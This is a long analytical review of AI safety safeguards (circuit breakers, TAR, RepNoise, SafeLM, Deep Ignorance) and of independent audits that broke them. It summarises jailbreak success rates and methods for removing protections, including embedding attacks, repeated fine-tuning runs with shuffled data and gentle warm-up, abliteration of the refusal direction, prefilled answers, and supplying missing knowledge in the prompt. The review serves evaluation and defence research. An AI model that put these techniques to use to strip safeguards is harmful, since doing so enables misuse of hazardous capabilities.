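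The testers had more success with Cygnet than with the simpler released checkpoint, although Cygnet had looked stronger in every automated test. Their comments suggest this was because Cygnet stayed coherent after a refusal, so they could keep working on it. Once the released checkpoint had produced gibberish, it went on doing so, and they had to go back or start again. One tester complained that it was "cheating", because certain words set off the gibberish and made normal conversation impossible. The released checkpoint's better result against the testers may therefore come partly from the same oversensitivity that Thompson and Sklar had found.

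Successful attacks on the released checkpoint took 13.9 minutes on average. That is not long, but it takes much more effort than running a script, and a delay can be useful even if the safeguard eventually fails. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, so the case for a safeguard that only delays attackers is weakest for the kind of model that university groups release.

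### The authors' reply

Before the code was public, Hendrycks had answered an early critic online under the name Dan H. He denied that the team had ever claimed to have solved jailbreaks "once and for all", but thought that jailbreaking was "genuinely harder now". The team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying, and people known for breaking models had struggled. He wrote that it would be "a tremendous advance" if outsiders needed more than a day. Cygnet may have fallen short of that standard, since a commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* linked to a report that someone had jailbroken it in three hours.

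This reply is consistent with the paper, which reports success rates above zero for both released checkpoints. It is less consistent with the abstract, which mentions powerful unseen attacks but not PAIR's 23.3% success rate against Mistral.

The critic had also predicted that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals and stops the answer if they look harmful, would work as well as circuit breakers. Hendrycks said the team might test one, and they added the results to the paper. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the attack success rate on Mistral was 14.3% for the best probe and 11.2% for circuit breakers. On Llama 3, the rates were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attacks didn't target the probe, which if anything helped it, so the critic's prediction was wrong. Testing the probe was a good way to answer the objection, and it gave readers a more useful comparison than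 the first version of the paper had.

Dan H wrote that the authors were not responsible for the hype, which he called "inevitable for most established researchers". He added that his earlier paper on dangerous knowledge would have made the news for its dataset alone, even without the method that critics thought the authors had oversold. If he is right, well-known researchers and alarming subjects attract attention anyway, and a group like his gains little from a stronger claim. But he was defending his own work, and a less famous group might need the stronger claim to get attention.

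### What the company adds

Researchers with a spin-off company can use the same safety claim to persuade a paper's reviewers and to help sell a product on the company's website. Zou and colleagues persuaded the reviewers at NeurIPS, which published their work in its main track in 2024.

In November 2026, Gray Swan told customers on its page *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* that years of research "power" its protection. The page lists academic papers with a conference or news outlet beside each, such as ICML for HarmBench and Forbes for circuit breakers. It still describes circuit breakers as "the first adversarially robust alignment technique", more than two years after Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate against them. The description omits the paper's restriction to single-turn conversations.

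The stronger wording on the sales page is what one would expect from a commercial motive. But it is weak evidence of why the researchers chose their words in 2024, because an abstract that appeals to customers will usually appeal to reviewers too. Separating the commercial motive from the academic one would require a paper on a similar safeguard that the same group wrote without a company. The string-searching paper from 2023 doesn't qualify because it describes an attack.

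The company's effect on what outsiders could check is clearer. Zou and colleagues made their boldest claims about Cygnet, whose weights were private. They described its other ingredients only in general terms, so readers can't tell how much of its 0.8% average came from circuit breakers. Anyone could download and attack the other two checkpoints, as Schwinn and Geisler did, but the embedding attack that broke both needs access to the weights, and Gray Swan never released Cygnet's. Li and colleagues asked the company for permission before testing Cygnet through its paid remote access. Gray Swan agreed, though a bad result could have lost it customers.

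## TAR and RepNoise, 2024: from "thousands" of steps to "hundreds"

Circuit breakers protect a model against jailbreaks but not against tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 on harmful conversations, using five settings. The average success rate of HarmBench jailbreaks rose from 1.4% to 84.8%. Six of the fifteen authors had worked on circuit breakers, so they were reporting a weakness in their own safeguard.

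Their paper introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a safeguard designed to survive this kind of retraining. A few months earlier, a group led from Dalhousie University in Canada had proposed another, called RepNoise. Both groups released their weights, and researchers at Princeton and Google broke both safeguards, partly just by repeating the original tests. TAR's developers had claimed in August 2024 that it withstood "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. In the ICLR 2025 conference version, they claimed "hundreds of steps".

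### RepNoise: turning harmful signals into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, argue that ordinary safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them, so a little fine-tuning brings them back. In their threat model, the attacker has the weights and a set of harmful questions and answers, and the defender can do nothing after release. An attack succeeds if it raises the model's harmfulness score above a threshold the defender has chosen. The defence works if reaching that threshold takes more training than the attacker can do.

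They also set three conditions that stop a defender from succeeding by ruining the model. The model must still perform well on harmless tasks, it must still be trainable for new harmless tasks, and the protection must extend to harmful examples the defender did not have.

RepNoise trains the model to minimise

total loss = loss on harmless text + α × distance of harmful representations from noise − β × loss on harmful text

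where α and β are constants, and the loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. The first term keeps the model good at harmless text, and the last makes it bad at harmful text. The middle term pushes the model's representations of harmful text, layer by layer, towards random numbers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the purpose as making harmful abilities hard to restore even for someone who has the weights.

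RepNoise includes a noise term because the other two terms aren't enough. When Rosati and colleagues trained a model without it, most of the change was in the last few layers, and strong attacks restored the harmful behaviour. The earliest layers mattered most. When the researchers prevented RepNoise from changing roughly the first ten, it gave no protection.

The main RepNoise test used Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and up to 10,000 harmful examples. A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Fine-tuning raised the unprotected model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and results on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

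Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could defeat RepNoise with more data, more aggressive training, or a different set of harmful questions. The last limit is serious because a real attacker is unlikely to use the defender's dataset. Their original title, which included the words "effectively prevents", did not reflect these limits. They later changed it to *Representation Noising: A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Finetuning*, and added to a footnote that readers should not yet consider the method a comprehensive defence.

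### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR starts with a similar idea. For its main use, withholding knowledge about weapons, the team first trains the model to turn its representations of the relevant text into random ones. This works until someone fine-tunes the model, so a second stage prepares the model for that:

1. Take the current weights, θ, and fine-tune them for 64 steps on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would.
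2. At several points along the way, measure how well the safeguard is holding up on text that the simulated attacker has not used.
3. Go back to θ and adjust it so that the same attack would have worked less well.
4. Repeat this 750 times with different simulated attacks.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

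Here attack(θ) is the set of weights the attacker ends up with, L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived, and L_retain is low when the model still handles harmless text as before. The two λs set the balance between these goals. For biosecurity, the team gave tamper resistance four times the weight of the other term. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a lot of computation, so they approximate the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

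Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an L_TR that made the attacker's loss as high as possible, but the loss shot up during the attacker's first few steps and then fell, so a patient attacker would recover the knowledge. They chose instead to maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so its entropy can be at most ln(128,256), or about 11.76, at which point the model is guessing completely at random. In training, this objective kept the simulated attacker from making progress for all 64 steps.

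Their threat model excludes jailbreaks and attackers who can afford a large share of pretraining costs, since those attackers could build their own model. All their attacks are forms of fine-tuning.

### WMDP and the August results

The team used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure whether a model still has dangerous knowledge. Several team members had helped create the benchmark. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 408 on chemical security and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

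WMDP is a proxy because its questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information, rather than the hazardous information itself, on the assumption that a model without the related knowledge will also lack the hazardous part. A low score is good only if the model still does well on other subjects, which the team checked with MMLU questions.

The unprotected 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores about 70% on the biosecurity questions. In the August paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The average results were impressive. On cybersecurity, for example, the attacked model scored 29.5% with TAR and between 39.4% and 40.6% with the four rival methods. The team concluded that strong tamper resistance might be possible for the first time.

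Tamirisa and colleagues also tried using TAR to preserve refusals, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3 and 74.5% against RepNoise. Before any tampering, they succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against ordinary Llama 3 (14.7%). Tamirisa and colleagues criticised earlier defences, including RepNoise, for limited robustness or for being tested against only a small set of attacks, and their own set of 28 attacks soon drew a similar complaint.

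### The first checkpoint and its replacement

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, chose to audit TAR and RepNoise because both papers defined a threat model and stated when the defence would count as failed. They kept their attacks within those threat models. Although Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton authors, had earlier published a rival method of making models hard to retrain, the auditors checked their set-up with both original teams and thanked members of both for comments on the paper.

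Even without tampering, TAR's first biosecurity checkpoint retained a good part of the knowledge that WMDP tests, but the usual way of scoring WMDP missed it. That method gives the model a plain question and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability of coming next. The checkpoint scored 24%, about what guessing would give. The auditors then put the same questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format, in which the model tends to answer in sentences. When GPT-4o or a person read those sentences and picked out the answer, accuracy was above 45%.

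On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues posted a notice in *tamper-resistance* (2024), the project's code repository, saying that they had found contamination in their training data and asking people to use a new checkpoint for evaluations. This contamination differed in kind from the Soofi S team's. TAR trains a model to forget one collection of text and retain another. The retain collection contained a significant amount of biology from the forget side, so the team had in effect been teaching the model some of the material it was supposed to forget.

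That mistake weakened the safeguard, so it did not benefit the authors, and their own test could not detect the flaw. Qi and colleagues describe the replacement as independent of their audit and confirm that it fixed the problem with the chat format, in which the new checkpoint still scores about 25%.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

The replacement checkpoint was also less useful. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often produced nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another language model, here GPT-2, to predict. Perplexity averaged 3.8 for the original model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR checkpoint's and 16.4 for the replacement's.

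The damage went well beyond biology. For each test below, the auditors tried two prompt formats and reported whichever made the model look better:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | First TAR checkpoint | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
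| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The August paper used only MMLU to measure the general ability of the weapons-knowledge models, and described the loss as a modest trade-off. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model can do reasonably well by preferring the right letter even if it can no longer write a coherent solution to a maths problem. Nearly everyone reports MMLU, so it was not chosen to flatter the result, but it happened to be one of the tests on which TAR did least damage.

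The last two rows show that both TAR checkpoints complied with openly harmful requests more often than the model they came from. Qi and colleagues suspect that the training weakened Llama 3's original refusals. A reader who sees "safe" on such a model's card could reasonably expect it to refuse more of these requests than an ordinary chat model.

### The same attack, five times

The auditors next repeated three of the August paper's fine-tuning attacks on the replacement checkpoint, using the original code and settings. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training examples.

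Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the auditors' results, but for each attack, the best of the auditors' five runs raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 60%, close to the unprotected model's level.

RepNoise failed in a similar way. The original code presented the attacker's training examples in the same order every time, so the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced that result, then tried five shuffled orders. In the more aggressive of the original attacks, the worst of the five harmfulness scores nearly matched the score for Llama 2 without RepNoise.

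Suppose a fine-tuning attack succeeds in 30% of runs. The chance of at least one success in five independent runs is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 83%

A researcher who runs this attack once will usually see it fail, and may honestly report that the safeguard resists it. But an attacker can run it five times, test each resulting model, and keep the best. Even if a defender runs the attack five times and it always fails, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because an attack with that rate fails five times in a row about 5% of the time.

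The TAR team had meant to vary the order of the examples in its tests. It later traced the problem to a standard software component that replaced its random seeds with a default one, so the tests repeated orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting this, the team saw the same variation as the auditors.

Qi and colleagues found other faults in the RepNoise code. It trained the attacking model partly on padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long, which may have weakened the attack. In addition, 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for both the defence and the attack. Both sides had effectively seen the test, so it is hard to tell which one this helped. When Qi and colleagues replaced the attack code with a widely used training library, the attacks on both safeguards became more reliable.

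### Why TAR's attackers sometimes failed

Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR resisted some attacks. At the start of those attacks, the attacker's loss jumped and the changes to the weights became enormous. The researchers suspect that these early changes wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When they used a common technique to keep the first training steps small, the model recovered most of its biosecurity knowledge every time, with about the same amount of computing.

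This resembles the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid by choosing entropy. Their objective kept the simulated attacker stuck for 64 steps, but an attacker who began more gently could get past the difficult part. This shows the value of an adaptive attack, because breaking TAR required understanding what stopped the ordinary attack but no new technique.

### Harmless data brings the knowledge back

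Both papers described their safeguards partly as removing or unlearning harmful information. The auditors tested this claim, reasoning that if a model has really lost some information, training it on data without that information should not bring it back.

They fine-tuned the replacement TAR checkpoint on biology text from the retain collection, which the TAR team had classified as material the model should keep. The checkpoint's WMDP biosecurity accuracy largely recovered. The knowledge must have already been in the weights, unless the retain text contained some of it. That is possible, because another language model had sorted the text and may have made mistakes. But a few stray passages seem unlikely to restore most of the answers to more than a thousand questions.

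Tamirisa and colleagues had run a similar test themselves, with economics. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The two results can both be right, because the economics training was gentler and on a more distant subject. It shows only that some harmless fine-tuning leaves TAR intact.

For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The auditors tried two sets, one drawn from Stanford's Alpaca data. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this type, so the outcome evidently depends on the details. The evidence against "removal" is also a little weaker here than for TAR. A harmfulness score mostly reflects whether the model complies, and a model can start complying again without regaining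 any particular fact, whereas compliance alone cannot produce a score over 60% on WMDP.

### Twenty variants of one attack

TAR's main results were averages over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks used the same dataset and basic approach, with different settings. The other eight used three other datasets. The test was therefore much narrower than the number of attacks suggests.

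One of the variations, which trains only a small set of added weights, did defeat TAR. Eric J. Wang had used the same method to reproduce Alpaca cheaply. Tamirisa and colleagues found and reported TAR's failure themselves, and said they expected future work to fix it easily. Only two of the 28 attacks used this method, so the failure had little effect on the average.

A made-up example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 27%, and two raise it to 65%. The average is

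(26 × 27 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 29.7%

That average is close to random guessing, but anyone who uses one of the two successful attacks gets a model that scores 65%. If the defenders add 20 more variants of an attack that fails, the average drops to 28.6% and the safeguard appears to have improved, although the model hasn't changed.

A claim that attackers cannot remove a safeguard should be judged by the worst result over all the attacks in the threat model, including repeated runs, because attackers can read the paper and choose what worked. An average would be a reasonable summary only if they chose their methods at random. Averages are still useful for comparing two versions of a method, since a defence that fails against two attacks in 28 is better than one that fails against 25. Tamirisa and colleagues were partly using them that way.

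Qi and colleagues recommend that authors either test everything their threat model allows or narrow the claim to what they have tested. They compare this to the certification of safes. One common rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes, and buyers still find it useful.

### What the revised paper changed

The later version of the TAR paper narrows the claim. The abstract claims resistance to "hundreds of steps", the threat model gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit, and the biosecurity tests consist of 26 attacks of 500 steps each. Tamirisa and colleagues explain the contaminated data and the shuffling fault in an appendix, and cite the audit. They report that TAR's resistance is consistent across different data orders for 500 steps and more variable after that.

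Most of the August attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so the typical test became half as long, and the longest became a tenth as long. But TAR's "hundreds" of steps still involved more data than RepNoise's "thousands" would have, because each step used more examples. At TAR's usual 64 examples a step, 500 steps use 32,000 examples. RepNoise's largest test used 10,000 examples, four at a time, which comes to 2,500 steps.

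The revision did not fix the averaging. According to the settings listed in the paper, 20 of the 26 remaining attacks use the same dataset, a slightly larger share than before. The team now runs each attack three times, which is an improvement, but reports the average of the three results rather than the worst.

The new average for biosecurity is 35.2%, compared with 28.1% before any attack and 70.5% for the unprotected model. Even if the two attacks that train added weights had both restored the model to 70.5%, they would account for less than half of the rise, so some of the other attacks must have recovered knowledge too. The abstract still states that "adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". A claim that most of the tested attacks failed within 500 steps would fit the results better.

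Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim about the attacker's effort, but their abstract still describes TAR as "preserving benign capabilities", even though the auditors found that the model could barely do school maths.

### What the revision reveals about motives

The TAR team did much of what critics ask for. They stated a threat model, released the weights and code, reported an attack that defeated their safeguard, discussed the audit with Qi and colleagues, and published a weaker claim when the evidence changed. Qi and colleagues credit the TAR and RepNoise teams with early progress on a hard problem, and accept that the safeguards may still make some attacks harder. Other groups have since tested TAR alongside many other safeguards.

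The authors changed "thousands" to "hundreds" after their results changed, and they gave a technical reason for the change. This is good evidence that they responded to correction, but it does little to show that academic incentives had inflated the original claim. "Thousands of steps" accurately described the tests as the team understood them in August. The tests were faulty, but nothing suggests that the authors knew this at the time.

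"Cannot remove" is harder to explain as an honest error, because the researchers already knew of a fine-tuning method that could. The paper discloses this method in its body, but the headline claim doesn't reflect it. A wish to impress reviewers would explain the omission, but so would the common habit of putting the main result in the abstract and the exceptions further down.

People outside academia also had a reason to welcome a strong claim. Tamirisa and colleagues argued that tamper resistance could help regulators, and that developers might be legally liable if criminals could easily retrain their models. Qi and colleagues note that SB 1047, a bill proposed in California in 2024, would also have made developers responsible for such misuse. If a safeguard really survived thousands of steps of tampering, a company could cite it as a reasonable precaution. There is no evidence that these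 interests influenced the claim's wording.

The public record also doesn't show who prompted the narrower claim. The authors may have decided on it when they found the shuffling fault, or the auditors or ICLR's reviewers may have pressed for it. ICLR accepted both the TAR paper and the audit that weakened it. Authors can revise a paper during review, so the acceptance alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were rewarding the claim of "thousands" of steps or the claim of "hundreds".

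## SafeLM and Deep Ignorance, 2025: two ways to describe safety built in during pretraining

RepNoise and TAR were meant to remove harmful abilities from models that had already learned them, but retraining brought much of that ability back. In 2025, two groups instead tried to control what a model learned by changing its pretraining text. An attacker has to teach from scratch any knowledge or habits the model never acquired.

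In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Carnegie Mellon University to build SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they call "natively safe". *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team removed text on certain biology topics from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and claimed that the models resisted a stated amount of retraining on those topics.

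### How the Carnegie Mellon group built SafeLM

The team trained SafeLM on 600 billion tokens, using the same design as SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face. The preprint has nine authors, all affiliated with Carnegie Mellon. Some also worked elsewhere, including Andy Zou of Gray Swan, who had led the work on circuit breakers.

The team first scored its web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using classifiers that it had checked against GPT-4's judgements. It then treated the text according to the score:

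- Text that scored 0 stayed as it was.
- A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
- Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

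Finally, the researchers inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text, so that the model would learn to expect the tag near harmful content. SafeBeam, a method of generating answers, uses these predictions. It is optional, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. At each step, SafeBeam compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. If four continuations have tag probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, SafeBeam drops the last two. It would still drop only the last two if the probabilities were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, because it only compares the options with one another.

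### What fell from 38.8% to 8.4%

In their abstract, Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. They measured this after they had given the models ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind often weakens a model's refusals. The result depended on the pretraining text:

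| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With tags added | 8.4% |

Removing the harmful text and doing nothing else made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that isn't trained on any harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

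The gap between SafeLM and an ordinary model also depended on the stage of training. Straight after pretraining, the attack success rate was 11% for SafeLM and 44% for the ordinary model. After safety training, both rates were close to zero, but the gap reopened after the maths fine-tuning. SafeLM's advantage after safety training was therefore that its refusals lasted longer.

Neither the preprint's abstract nor the reworded one that Maini and colleagues published in the NeurIPS 2025 main conference track mentions the maths fine-tuning, so a reader could easily think that 38.8% describes an ordinary safety-trained model as released. This looks more like loose wording than exaggeration, because refusals that persist after retraining are arguably a more useful result than a lower score on a fresh model. The conference abstract drops the preprint's claim to "the largest synthetic safety dataset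 to date".

Both abstracts also report no loss of performance. Across nine general benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 42.8% and the version with everything except the tags averaged 42.9%. But on some of these benchmarks, the ordinary model's score had little room to fall. It scored 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The preprint is inconsistent about harmless requests that sound harmful. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", while its results section reports no apparent loss of helpfulness.

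### Putting "safe" in the name

The word "Toward" in the paper's full title, *Safety Pretraining: Toward the Next Generation of Safe AI*, makes it an ambition rather than a claim about this model. The abstract describes a method that "builds safety into the model from the start". The other descriptions are less cautious. On the project's website, Maini and colleagues call SafeLM "natively safe before any RLHF", meaning before the usual training on human feedback. In the Hugging Face model card for *SafeLM-1.7B*, the version without instruction training, they call it "our natively safe base model", publishing under the name locuslab. This version completed 11% of harmful prompts.

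The model card for the instruction-tuned version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, also uses the phrase "natively safe". It lists the training settings and links to the paper, but has no threat model, test results or limitations. Its sample code loads the model under a longer name that lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education. That name omits the tags, and the code doesn't include SafeBeam. If the name lists every training method used, the 20.0% in the table is a better guide to this checkpoint than the 8.4% in the abstract.

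A model's name is harder to qualify than a sentence in a paper. Rosati and colleagues could drop "effectively prevents" from the title of their RepNoise paper, but other researchers have to write "SafeLM" even when they report that it failed. Hugging Face showed 32 downloads in a month for the instruction version and 14 for the base model, so the name doesn't seem to have attracted many users. One small research model can't show whether calling a model "safe" helps attract users, but it does show that the word alone doesn't guarantee them.

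### How SafeLM did in later tests

Li, Tang and colleagues tested SafeLM at Tsinghua University while developing a rival method, described in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). They confirmed that SafeLM almost never complied with plain harmful requests, but neither did an ordinary model of the same size with standard safety training. Both models often complied when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer or used the string-searching attack.

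A second study used only attacks that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* appears on ICML's 2026 programme, which doesn't say whether it is a main-conference or a workshop paper. For *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, researchers compared three models:

- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct
- Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba
- Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, the kind meant to ruin a model if someone retrains it for harm

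One type of attack combined malicious standing instructions with a pre-written start to the model's answer. The other suppressed the internal signal behind refusals. The abstract reports "substantial increases in harmful response rates" but gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it which of the three models resisted the attacks best. It also describes the safeguards as designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, whereas Maini and colleagues had tested SafeLM by fine-tuning it on harmless maths. Still, describing a model simply as "safe" gives other researchers reason to test it against any kind of attack.

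An earlier study of the second type of attack was kinder to SafeLM. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, took ten models, including six checkpoints from the SafeLM project, and gave each 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the attack. Abliteration finds a direction v in the model's internal signals that seems to carry refusal, and subtracts it:

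new signal = h − α × (h · v) × v

where h is the original signal, h · v measures how far h points along v, and α sets how much to remove. If h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α is 1, the new signal is (0, 4).

The checkpoint trained on rewritten text but without refusals or tags refused harmful prompts most often before the attack, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The checkpoint trained with the full recipe still refused most harmful prompts after the attack and changed the least of the six. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant signals more widely, which makes them harder to remove.

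The test was not fully independent, because Sachin Goyal, one of SafeLM's lead authors, was on the team. The attack may also have been weak. It had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3, although earlier work had found a previous Qwen model highly vulnerable. To find v, the team split the examples into harmful and harmless groups, subtracted each group's average signal from its own examples, and looked for the main direction of variation. That removes the average difference between the two groups, which an attacker would most want to find. A better choice of v might have done more damage, which could explain why the ICML abstract is more pessimistic.

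SafeLM did badly against harmful fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate rose above 75% for both SafeLM and the ordinary model, and stayed above 60% when SafeLM used SafeBeam, although the Tsinghua team had helped the defence by mixing about 30 safety examples into the attacker's data. Under these conditions, the attack success rate against their own method was only 7.0%. But their method also relied on the model's provider controlling how people ran it, and with both kinds of help removed, the rate was 79.5%. They report this failure themselves and call resistance to open fine-tuning an unsolved problem.

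### Removing a subject instead of a habit

O'Brien and colleagues had the narrower goal of keeping a model from learning biology related to biological weapons. They used a language model to collect 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. A weaker filter did the same in the main part, but in the final part of training it kept documents that a classifier rated as harmless.

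Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed, but pretraining itself was expensive. One model took about five days on 128 H100s, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four GPUs for a few days and could not have done this pretraining.

The team measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that TAR's developers used. It found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer each time. Three existing models also answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, only the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported results for the remaining 868 questions as well:

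| Model | All questions | Questions that are harder to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

On the harder questions, the unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing and the strongly filtered model scored 9.7 points above it, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The remaining advantage may therefore come from skill at multiple-choice tests, but "ignorance" describes the filtered models' results better when they judge each answer separately than when they see all the options together.

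### 10,000 steps, and the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' resistance to tampering by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. At 16 examples a step, that makes 160,000 examples, five times as many as in TAR's usual 500-step test. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the existing safeguards they compared it with, which were versions of circuit breakers. The team left out TAR because it was expensive to train and earlier audits had found that it damaged the model.

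Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly defeated circuit breakers. TAR failed a similar but harder test when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary biology, which is much closer to the missing subject than general Wikipedia text is.

Like TAR's, the main results are averages rather than worst cases, here over four fine-tuning runs with a band to show the spread.

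O'Brien and colleagues question whether 10,000 steps is enough, calling it "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training text would be a bigger obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its questions and datasets. Someone who had already gathered the truly dangerous material would also need the model less.

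Deep Ignorance found a more basic weakness by putting the missing information in the prompt. The test used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model answered well when it received the abstract along with the question. Filtering had removed facts from the model but not its ability to read and use them, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what it lacked. Adding circuit breakers made the models fail even when they were given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

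*Deep Ignorance* discloses in its abstract that filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. In the body, O'Brien and colleagues play down the danger by pointing out that a person could find the same facts with a search engine. That is a fair reply for facts that are easy to find and understand, but a weaker one if the model can explain a paper that its user could not follow.

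### Why filtering worked for one and not the other

Filtering alone made Maini and colleagues' model less safe, yet it was the strongest part of Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering removes knowledge more easily than habits. A model must learn a specific fact about a virus before it can state it, and such facts come from a small share of documents. But a model can pick up the habit of complying with harmful requests or writing insults from almost any text, because neither takes rare knowledge.

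They tested this on two models from the SafeLM project, an ordinary one and a filtered one. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. This supports the hypothesis and agrees with the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% that Maini and colleagues reported. It doesn't count against the full SafeLM recipe, which adds rewriting and refusals because filtering alone had failed.

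An experiment by Li and colleagues at Tsinghua suggests that even knowledge can be hard to filter. They invented a set of drugs and effects. A model could learn that drug B causes heart failure, as a warning about side effects, but was supposed to refuse questions asking which drug causes heart failure. They removed every text that gave the dangerous answer directly. The model still inferred it from the warnings, and attackers got it 30.6% of the time by supplying the start of the answer. Removing the warnings as well stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

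Deep Ignorance avoided most of that loss, at least on the tests its developers chose. They measured general knowledge with MMLU but excluded its questions on virology and medical genetics, because these overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. The exclusion is consistent with their claim of no loss to "unrelated capabilities", but the model would probably be less useful to a virology student.

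### The two descriptions side by side

| | SafeLM | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | States the intended result, safety | States that knowledge is missing, and which filter the team used |
| Main claim | "Natively safe" | Little biothreat knowledge, and resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining |
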